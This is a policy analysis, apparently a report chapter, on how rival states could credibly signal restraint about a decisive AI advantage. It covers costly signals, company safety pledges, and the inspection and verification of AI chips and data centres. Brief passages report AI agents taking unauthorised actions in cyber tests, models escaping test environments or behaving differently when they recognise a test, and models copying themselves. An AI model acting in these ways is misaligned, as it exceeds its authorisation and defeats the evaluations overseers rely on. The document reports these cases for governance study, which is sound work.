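*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals in the extreme case where AI was about to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way across all forms of power and keep that position indefinitely. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it. Restraint means not using the advantage to threaten another country's survival, which is a narrower promise than limiting what a state builds. Here, a sincere state is one that would keep that promise, and an insincere state is one that would exploit the advantage.

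In their model, the leading state chooses a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If it does not, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose that exploiting the advantage is worth 100 to an insincere leader and nothing to a sincere one, and that a preventive war costs each side 20. The sincere leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. The insincere leader would accept up to 120, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to exploit the advantage. It can therefore match any sunk cost that a sincere leader would accept and still exploit the advantage later. Installment costs also fail to distinguish the two, because the leader must bear them whatever it does later.

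A penalty that depends on later conduct works differently because it can remove the gain from breaking a promise. If the penalty for exploiting the advantage is 50, the insincere leader can make the promise, break it and still gain 50. If the penalty is 100 or more, it gains nothing by breaking the promise. A reducible cost has the same effect if the leader hands over a deposit worth at least 100 and gets it back only if it keeps the promise.

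Sincere and insincere leaders would both accept these terms to avoid a war, so the other state still cannot tell which kind it faces. It is still safe, because neither kind will exploit the advantage. An observer should therefore estimate separately whether a rival is sincere and whether it will comply. A well-designed penalty can raise the estimated chance of compliance to 90% while leaving the estimated chance of sincerity at 40%.

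Patell and Guest find an exception in which a penalty does separate sincere leaders from insincere ones. An insincere leader might prefer going to war immediately to holding the advantage without using it, perhaps because they fear the rival would build its own. In this example, a penalty of at least 120 would make such a leader refuse to make the promise.

The result for sunk costs assumes that both kinds of leader pay the same amount for the same signal. That is reasonable for a testing facility but less so for an idle data centre, where the insincere state loses more. But a signal would separate the two leaders here only if it cost the insincere one more than 120 and the sincere one no more than 20, a ratio above 6, compared with 2 in the opening example. Sunk costs become less useful as the prize for deception grows beyond a few months' lead.

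#### Why even penalties may fail

One difficulty, which the authors call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty has to deter a state that has become much stronger since it made the promise. If AI multiplies the size of the American economy, a deposit that looks enormous today may later be too small to matter. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in the future, but a dominant state might no longer need their help.

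The type-shift problem is that a state can change its mind, or its government. Suppose the rival would lose 400 if the leading state exploited its advantage, compared with 20 in a preventive war. The rival would attack if it saw more than a 5% chance (20/400) that the leading state, though sincere today, would later exploit its advantage. An American election could easily create that much doubt. So could the advantage itself, if having great power makes officials want to use it. Continued talks help a little because they give the rival new evidence about the people now in charge.

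Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would serve as a deposit, and the question of when to return it would not arise because the United States could keep using them. But a dominant United States might take the chips back by force, and a deposit large enough to matter might be more than any Congress would approve. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

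The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties. Any participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The accused state therefore could not escape sanctions merely by persuading others to do nothing. However, the more automatic a penalty is, the more damage a false alarm or forged evidence can do.

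A state could instead make exploitation impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuse to use them. If the limit were irreversible, it would hold under any later government. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to confirm that no secret system existed. An apparently harmless research model could also help invent weapons or build a successor without the limit. Hardware that enforces limits on AI chips might take several more years to develop.

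#### What uncertainty leaves open

These difficulties are worst when the rival is certain that the advantage is coming and that the leader will abuse it. Real governments are much less sure. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would reach it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then exploit it. The combined probability is 6% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4), just above the 5% at which the rival would attack. A modest signal that reduced the last estimate from 40% to 30% would lower the total to 4.5%, below that threshold.

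The rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise needs to last only until then. That makes it worth trying measures that cannot guarantee the promise, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty or requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Such measures need some care, since new rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might convince a rival that those weapons are on the way.

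Patell and Guest write about American promises and leave open how other countries would adapt them, but the calculation isn't specific to the United States. A Chinese lead would raise the same doubts in Washington. Both governments are more likely to respond to distrust by racing harder than by attacking. A state loses less by racing than by going to war, so it may race at a much lower level of suspicion, and reassurance may have to reduce suspicion further.

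### Whether people read costly signals correctly

A signal that in theory separates sincere states from insincere ones doesn't help an observer who misreads it. Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. They then learned that the threat carried one of the four kinds of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

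| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High costs made threats more credible than free ones for every kind of cost except installment costs, where the increase could have been chance. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, average credibility was slightly lower than for a free threat. People may take a small payment as a sign that the sender would not make a larger one, so a government that offers a token concession should not expect much credit for it.

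The first column of the table gives some reason for caution about Quek's conclusion that reducible costs have a distinctive power. The threats in that column all cost nothing, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four descriptions. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in any of the other three experiments. At the high level, reducible costs were rated only slightly above tied hands (4.95 versus 4.91). Much of their apparent advantage comes from an unusually low rating at zero cost, which may reflect the wording.

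Reassurance may be harder to convey than the threats these participants judged. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) found that a representative sample of Americans saw another country's mobilisation of a small part of its army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some of this caution is sensible, because insincere states have a reason to fake friendliness, while few states have a reason to fake hostility. But giving every withdrawal the same low weight, whatever its size, would be a mistake.

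Beliefs about foreign affairs also affect how people interpret a concession. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 Iran deal. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds after a costly signal, so these signals pushed opinions further apart. In Washington or Beijing, a real concession on AI might mainly persuade officials who already favoured cooperation.

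An earlier set of games by Quek shows the same gap between how senders use a signal and how receivers respond to it. He randomly gave some senders a stronger incentive to follow through on a threat, and designed one version so that, in theory, only those senders would pay for a costly signal. They did pay more often than the other senders, so the payment was informative, but receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not they saw it.

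The participants were all members of the public or students, whereas officials have more experience and more at stake. Quek cites a study in which a highly elite group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did, so experience may not remove the problem. An observer can guard against the problem by estimating both probabilities before the rival acts. A sincere state can help by explaining what an insincere one would lose by doing the same.

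### The commitments that companies and governments have made

Companies have made most of the AI safety commitments so far, so these commitments are weaker evidence about states, though still relevant. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. Washington has at least as much reason to connect Chinese companies with their government.

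The table gives rough guesses of how often several kinds of commitment and conduct would occur under a sincere government and under an insincere one. It starts from a 40% estimate that the state is sincere.

| Observation | If sincere | If insincere | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its leading companies sign voluntary safety pledges | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 43% |
| They have not fulfilled the pledges a year later | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 33% |
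| A state-backed laboratory publishes a risk framework and test results | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 47% |
| A leading company weakens its promise to pause | 60% | 70% | 0.86 | 36% |
| The state passes a binding rule that delays its own best models | 20% | 5% | 4 | 73% |

#### The Seoul pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to look for severe risks in their most advanced models, set thresholds the models should not cross and plan what to do if one did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI signed. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar promises at home.

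So many competitors are on the two lists that an outsider can learn very little from a signature, but the differences between the texts are more useful. Both include adversarial testing and openness about what models can do. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line about open-source models, while the Seoul text concentrates on the thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for the industry. A threshold with a planned response is the part of such a pledge most likely to hurt an insincere signatory, because the signatory may have to stop when its model becomes powerful enough to be valuable.

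Chinese pledges may reveal slightly more about the government's plans than American ones, which usually reveal more about the company making them than about the White House. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised the Chinese commitments. The alliance's earlier recommendations became a foundation for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a voluntary Chinese promise can be an early draft of a law.

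Compliance has been poor. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes global compliance with the Seoul pledges as patchy and reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. DeepSeek did not join a second, slightly expanded round of the domestic commitments that summer. But a company may fail to fulfil a pledge because it lacks the staff or methods to test for severe risks, and Chinese work on such tests was much less mature than American or British work. This could happen to companies in a sincere state as well as an insincere one, so the ratio in the table is 0.75 and not lower. The explanation becomes less plausible every year, and it is less plausible for Western companies with large safety teams that miss their own deadlines.

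#### The Shanghai AI Lab framework

In the summer of 2025, Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a detailed procedure for managing the risks of advanced models. They also used software from Britain's AI safety institute to analyze the risks posed by Chinese and foreign models, and published the results. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step because Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to dangers such as models that deceive their users or help spread weapons of mass destruction.

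The work is mostly a sunk cost, and a fairly small one. Patell and Guest note that research into making models follow instructions is a weak signal because developers and governments want it anyway, and the same is true of risk testing. Publishing unfavourable results about Chinese models is more informative, since the laboratory could have tested only foreign ones. Neither publication obliges another Chinese company to delay a release. But a government cannot credibly promise to stop at a dangerous ability until it can detect one, so testing makes it possible to agree later to commitments that an insincere state would find harder to make.

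#### Anthropic's promise to pause

The American company Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to a model's abilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

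Anthropic's original pledge constrained the company in a way that most Seoul signatories had not clearly constrained themselves. It named an action that would hurt the company and attached a condition to it. Anthropic had also cultivated a reputation for safety, which breaking the pledge would damage. The company evidently preferred to face criticism for revising the pledge than to risk falling behind. Observers should now give less weight to similar promises from other companies, especially those with less of a safety reputation to lose.

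The company may still have meant the promise. A sincere state in the earlier game holds back only when it expects its rival to do the same, and a company in a race faces the same calculation. The revised policy makes that condition explicit. The American government neither made nor withdrew the promise, so Beijing should not treat the revision as Washington's decision. But the revision does show Beijing that an agreement between states cannot rely much on voluntary company pledges.

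#### Rules that slow a state's own developers

A government that passes a law delaying its own best models gives up something an insincere state badly wants. The delay is like the first step in Kydd's model. An insincere state will accept a delay of a week, but even a sincere one may refuse a delay of a year for fear that its rival will race ahead. The most informative length is somewhere in between, and it gets shorter as distrust grows.

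To test a state's sincerity, AI rules would have to cover its most capable models, including those it builds for its armed forces, and let a regulator stop training or release. An insincere state has little reason to avoid rules on deepfakes, harmful content or the use of personal data. These may protect people, but a government can adopt them for domestic reasons while encouraging its laboratories to train the largest models they can. China's leaders called for an AI safety supervision system in 2024, as AI Frontiers recounts, and many observers expected an institute that would test advanced models at home. The association that appeared the next year was mainly a platform for talking to foreigners.

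A legislature could reduce the risk to a sincere state by making a limit take effect only when the rival adopts an equivalent one. The state gives up little if the rival refuses, so such a law also appeals to an insincere state that expects a refusal. The rival can test whether the state is sincere by adopting an equivalent limit. A sincere state would let its own limit take effect, while an insincere state would have to repeal the law, exempt its leading companies or claim that the rival's limit was defective to avoid being bound.

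A regulator's past decisions are better evidence of a state's sincerity than its powers. If the regulator has held back a leading national company's model for months while a foreign competitor released one, the government has already accepted a disadvantage that most insincere states would avoid. A strict law may require an insincere state to give up almost nothing if the regulator has approved every important model on schedule.

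## Acceptance of inspection and data sharing

An idle data centre or a cap on training reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of check: national technical means, such as satellites, which need nobody's permission; methods that need the suspected country's approval; and methods that depend on rules for advanced chips. No government can stop a satellite from photographing its data centres, so the photographs are no evidence that the government is willing to be checked. How the government responds to a request for access is better evidence, because an insincere state usually has more to hide.

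### Five kinds of access

A government can show a rival its methods for testing models, its incident reports, the models themselves in joint tests, its records of chip use, and its data centres. The list runs roughly from least to most revealing, and an insincere state generally gives up more at each step.

An insincere state gives up almost nothing by publishing its test methods, since they show how it measures danger and very little about what it has built. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Britain's AI safety institute and a Singaporean foundation have both released testing software, which an international network of institutes used in a pilot exercise. The exception is elicitation, meaning techniques for drawing the best possible performance out of a model. Some developers now build one such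 technique, telling a model to think step by step, into their products. A state that wants to comply in form only can publish its easy tests and keep the serious ones secret, or publish good tests that it never runs on its best model.

Incident reports are a little more revealing, because a model that breaks out of a test environment must be capable of doing so. In August 2026, as Dong recounts, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. Anyone who read the report learned about the models' abilities as well as their faults. An insincere state that reported honestly would therefore reveal some of its progress and damage its reputation somewhat. It could avoid both by reporting only minor accidents, or only those that journalists had already found. This is easy because rivals have no common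 definition of an AI incident. A report sent through the US-China incident channel, or any other, is better evidence of sincerity if it embarrasses the sender and contains information that was not already public.

The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. Rivals who did the same would let each other's experts use a model, perhaps one not yet on sale. An insincere state would reveal how far ahead it was, though it could still protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. It could also comply in form only by submitting an older or deliberately weakened model. The rival would need proof that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses, which is much harder to get than a test score. Dong also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

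Records of chip use show which chips ran which jobs, and for how long. Accurate records would rule out secret training on the declared chips, but an insincere state could still describe a forbidden run as ordinary work, divide it into pieces below the reporting threshold, or use undeclared chips. A state reluctant to share these records can start by declaring only which chips it owns. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider this much less sensitive, because a list of sites reveals little about how the models work. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although an enemy could have used the information to choose targets.

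Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, attach sensors and look for tampering. An insincere state loses the chance to cheat at any site they can visit on short notice. If it chooses the site and the date, it loses very little, because it can show inspectors a compliant site and train its model elsewhere. Honest hosts also have reason to worry because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, inspectors could learn about the building's security systems and the weaknesses of its hardware. The order of the list is only approximate, and inspectors might well learn more from a minute-by-minute chip log than from a guided tour.

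### Why a sincere state may refuse

Limits on weapons would save both sides money, yet states seldom agree to them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could dispel fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors look, so that fear does not fully explain why agreements are rare. However, inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own government win a war or an arms race, a problem the paper calls the transparency-security trade-off.

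In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds within a given period with probability λ. Success leaves the state better off by *G* than if its rival had caught and punished it. A deal saves both sides the cost of racing, and *S* is the saving that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. Monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state complies if

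[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward it expects to lose by cheating, either because the finished weapon becomes visible or because monitors find the attempt first. The right side is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of the attempt.

If *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2, monitoring must catch at least 33% of attempts to deter a state whose attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance is 20%, monitoring must catch 87.5%. Suppose that any access good enough to catch more than half of attempts would also reveal so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible in the 10% case, with monitoring that catches between 33% and 50% of attempts, but not in the 20% case, where any access that was enough for the rival would be unsafe for the state. An AI project that could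 produce a decisive system after a few months of secret training would resemble the 20% case.

A sincere state would also refuse the dangerous level of access, because it would be harmed whether or not it planned to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this fear in British documents from between the world wars. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have discovered how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A government short of working AI chips might hide its chip records for the same reason. The naval powers did limit large warships in those years, but they did not need inspectors because spies and newspapers could count battleships under construction.

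Iraq's case suggests that obstructing inspectors is not reliable evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. That office was also responsible for hiding the programmes, so inspectors had good reason to examine it. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested Saddam might also fear for his regime.

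The officials were wrong about what Iraq had, but they may have been right about its intentions. Iraq was hardly sincere, since it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Its refusals were poor evidence of what it had or what it intended, because fear of a coup would have led it to refuse anyway.

Coe and Vaynman show that officials in several eras worried that inspectors would learn too much. A state that is hiding something forbidden can also use this worry as an excuse. An observer therefore needs to know whether inspection would really expose the secrets that the state says it is protecting.

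### Whether AI secrets can be kept apart

In later work, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology largely determine how bad the trade-off is: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how far it is integrated into the rest of a country's military and economy. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses resemble each other, and they see more that is unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely integrated.

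AI in general does badly on both counts. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this in *The Manhattan Trap*, but make an exception for artificial superintelligence, a system far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A project to build one would need the very largest data centres, which makes it easy to distinguish from most civilian work, and nobody would depend on the system before it existed. States could reduce the remaining risk by keeping the clusters that train such a system separate from the computers that run AI for their armed forces, so that inspectors could visit the training clusters without seeing the military computers.

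Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a single cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Moving these tasks into separate buildings would help protect secrets during inspections, but the government would need spare chips in each building and would lose the freedom to move work around in a crisis. Separation also wouldn't protect secrets about training itself, including the model's weights and the methods that produced them. Those may be worth more to a rival than anything in the military building.

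The exempt building would also be an obvious place to cheat. If it had enough chips to train a large model, the rival would want to inspect it too, and the trade-off would return. The two sides might agree to cap its size or to monitor only its total power use. Even that could fail if abilities come increasingly from running a model for longer instead of training a bigger one. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain abilities this way without a new training run. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the project will no longer stand out if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

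They also argue that checks can be far from perfect and still support an agreement. In their illustrative figures, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. A state with these preferences should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, compared with 50% for the sincere state in the earlier table. The low threshold depends on both governments believing that a race would probably end in war, an uncontrollable system or the collapse of their own political order. A government that expects to win safely has different preferences, and weak checks would let it cheat.

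The reply in *The Manhattan Trap* therefore works fairly well for a cap on the largest training runs, as long as those runs still need huge, recognisable sites, but much less well for limits on what models can do. It also gives observers a sign to look for, because a state that expects to accept inspection has a reason to move its military computing away from its largest training clusters in advance. Such a move is only modest evidence of sincerity, since armed forces often keep classified work separate anyway.

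### What can be checked now

Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking a state's compliance with AI rules into four claims: the state did what it declared with its chips, what it declared was within the rules, it did nothing else substantial on those chips, and it has no large collection of undeclared chips. They describe six kinds of check, each of which could in principle cover all four claims for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

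| Kind of check | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of its own work for confidential analysis | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with what the owner declared | Needs research, and the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
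| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Needs research, new sensors and secure computers to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Could start soon, but depends on how well people lie |
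| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use already, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the findings |

The checks that could start soon depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Technical checks might eventually be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around them until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that most individual mechanisms are technologically immature, but argues that several imperfect ones could work together.

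The most advanced experiments concern confidential testing. A chip feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties enter encrypted information into a chip that will run only a program both have approved. One side could supply a secret test and the other a secret model, and only the result would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The trial is encouraging, but the partners were friendly. A rival state would have far more reason to attack the chip and might not trust the company that made it.

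The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal check would show whether a state is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. Its *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explores how this might work for five families of possible agreements. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Dong makes much the same case from Beijing, proposing tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights. American and Chinese specialists thus largely agree on what they would like to build. That agreement is a better basis for joint work than either side's assurances, but the specialists have not shown that such a system would withstand an attack by a state.

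Like the limit-enforcing chips mentioned earlier, such tools may take years to develop, and nuclear monitoring took longer. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A government that wants an AI agreement soon should be funding this research now. One that says it will accept limits once they can be verified, but funds no work on verification, may be postponing those limits indefinitely.

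### Why a secret project is the hardest thing to rule out

The fourth claim, that no undeclared cluster exists, differs from the others because inspectors do not know where to look. It also tends to limit the detection rate of the whole system. If checks would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, a careful cheat will hide a cluster, and the system's real detection rate will be about 30% however much is spent on inspecting declared sites.

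Katzke and Futerman think a state would find it extremely difficult to hide a large project, because satellites and other national means would reveal the construction of an enormous data centre. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because a state might hide its sites or disperse its chips among many of them, and finding a data centre reveals little about what its owner does there. The two views are compatible for now. A satellite can find a huge new building much more easily than ten ordinary ones whose chips work together, and it cannot show whether a known building is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

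Inspectors can improve their chances by tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. If they know how many advanced chips a country has received, they can check that the chips are still where the country declared them. This works only if the original count was right and no secret production or smuggling has added more chips since. It also gets harder over time because, as chips improve and training methods become more efficient, a smaller hidden cluster can do the same work. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could indefinitely prevent violations that require a fixed amount of computing power.

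A clean inspection record is therefore often weak evidence of sincerity, as in the earlier example of a hidden training run. If a state is initially judged 40% likely to be sincere, and every insincere state runs a secret project, then finding nothing raises that estimate to only 49% when inspections would detect 30% of such projects, compared with 77% when they would detect 80%. In practice, insincere states may wait for a better moment to cheat, which would make both increases smaller.

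Daley concludes that nobody will be able to prove that a state is not cheating. The practical aim is to detect serious cheating in time to respond, which for AI means before the state has finished training the model and copied it. How much remaining uncertainty to accept is a political decision. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three on-site inspections a year for a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither number came from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

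A government can also block an agreement by demanding certainty, which no inspection can provide. Some demands for more access address real gaps in a proposal, while others come from people who would object to any agreement and present their opposition as a technical concern. One way to distinguish them is to ask a government in advance how large a violation the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. If it raises the standard every time engineers meet it, without identifying a new method of cheating, it probably does not want the agreement.

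### When the exchange is a way to collect information

In July 2026 several former American officials defended the new talks with China on national security grounds. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

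Chu's remarks are weak evidence that the United States is using the dialogue as cover. She no longer speaks for the government, and someone making a case to an American audience will naturally emphasise American interests. A sincere government would also want most of this information, because it cannot judge a shared danger without knowing what the other side is building. Still, her remarks give Chinese officials a sensible reason to reveal less, and American officials should assume that their Chinese counterparts are listening just as carefully.

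How much a rival could gain from an exchange depends on its subject. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating on safety research. The work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They assess four areas of work for these risks.

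| Area | What an insincere partner could gain | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Knowledge of the other side's hardware, or a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance | Develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Shared protocols and incident standards | Rules that favour its own companies | Write down only what both sides already know, and avoid sensitive subjects |
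| Shared infrastructure | Computing power or software that it can turn to other uses | Share general testing software and leave out sensitive national systems |
| Evaluations and joint tests | Elicitation techniques, or knowledge of cyber and weapons risks | Begin with less sensitive subjects and use secure test environments |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and shared protocols to be the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. Developing inspection tools together reveals much less than letting a rival use them on your systems. The assessment covers technical risks and does not compare the benefits. A shared protocol may be safe mainly because it requires so little of anyone, in which case agreeing to it is also poor evidence of sincerity.

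Some safety knowledge is worth giving to a rival outright. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. An AI equivalent might be a method for stopping a model from copying itself, if the method did not also make the model more capable.

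*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools which improve monitoring can make arms control harder when they also improve espionage. AI may complicate its own verification in this way. Daley explains that even a series of summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. The rival could also store the data and analyse them later with a better model. A worried state then shares less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

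Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. He regards it as unproven against a state, but it suggests a way to test the motives of the side asking for access. A check that reveals only whether a training run stayed below the limit gives a government that wants restraint most of what it needs, but gives one seeking information very little. A government that rejects every filtered check and insists on the raw data has given its rival a reason to suspect it, and should at least be able to explain how someone could fool the filter.

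### How to read a refusal

A refusal is stronger evidence when the request was easy to grant, as in the earlier workshop example. The table extends the method to all five kinds of access, using illustrative guesses about how many states of each type would agree. Its last row is the earlier inspection example.

| Request | Sincere states that agree | Insincere states that agree | Likelihood ratio if the state agrees | Likelihood ratio if it refuses |
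|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test methods | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Report serious incidents | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Test models jointly | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| Share records of chip use | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Admit inspectors to data centres | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 0.74 |

An observer who starts with a 40% estimate that the rival's cooperation is sincere should lower that estimate to 21% if the rival won't publish its test methods, but only to 33% if it refuses an inspection. These figures are guesses, and they assume that any agreement is genuine. A state that lets inspectors into one building of its choice, with a month's notice, has agreed to much less than the last row describes.

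The details of the request also matter, because the same inspection can expose more in one country than in another. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state with a free press and civilian-owned facilities has less left to reveal than one whose government controls the news and whose army runs the relevant sites. By this reasoning, a visit to a privately owned American data centre would usually expose less than a similar visit in China, so a Chinese refusal should count somewhat less against Beijing. But whichever country has the better models has more technical secrets to lose, which may support the opposite conclusion.

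A state that refuses one kind of access can offer another, and the offer is often more informative than the refusal. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any place and any time. American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. This retreat did not prove bad faith. The Americans instead proposed narrower inspections and a sensor for a missile factory, which could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987.

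The sensor was a good substitute because it provided the information that the original inspections were meant to provide. Similarly, a state that will not share its AI chip logs might offer a tap that reports only whether a run exceeded the limit. Another workshop on test methods would not provide that information. Dong's proposal for independent tests that protect model weights would be a serious substitute for more intrusive access, but it comes from an academic. If the Chinese government officially made the same offer, with a date and a named model, the offer and Washington's reply would each be real evidence about the government making it.

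Reciprocity is another sign to look for. A state that offers to open its sites if its rival does the same has accepted a burden that depends on the rival's answer, unlike one that demands access and offers none. The offer can be a bluff, but the rival can test it by accepting, perhaps for a single site and a short trial. The rival should also check that equal terms impose roughly equal burdens, since a rule that opens every privately owned data centre but exempts every military one would favour the country that keeps more of its chips with the army.

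Baker and colleagues note that if a state refuses inspection after signing an agreement, inspectors could presume a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make non-cooperation a violation in itself. Without such a rule, a state that was cheating could avoid detection by refusing inspection. But Iraq was also under an international obligation to admit inspectors, and the presumption that it was hiding weapons turned out to be false. A government can punish a refusal to keep the rule effective without assuming it knows what the other state is hiding, if anything.

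Refusals become more informative as ways to protect secrets improve. A state that refuses an inspection in 2026 because inspectors might steal its model weights has a good reason, since nobody has a tested way to prevent such theft. If engineers from both countries later build a device that protects the weights, and the state helps test it, that reason no longer applies. A second refusal, especially one that cites a new secret, should then lower an observer's estimate that the state is cooperating sincerely much more than the first did.

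## What a government says and does at home and abroad

A government that keeps inspectors out of its data centres still publishes laws, speeches and budgets. Observers need no one's permission to compare those meant for foreigners with those meant for its own officials, companies and voters. If a government promises restraint abroad while urging a race at home, the difference needs to be explained. The comparison is easy to get wrong, though, because officials also have honest reasons to tell different audiences different things.

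### How to compare the messages

The comparison has five steps.

1. Choose one narrow point. "China supports AI safety" is too vague to check, but a text either requires a person to approve every military strike or does not.
2. Collect statements on that point from the same few months, and note the main audience for each.
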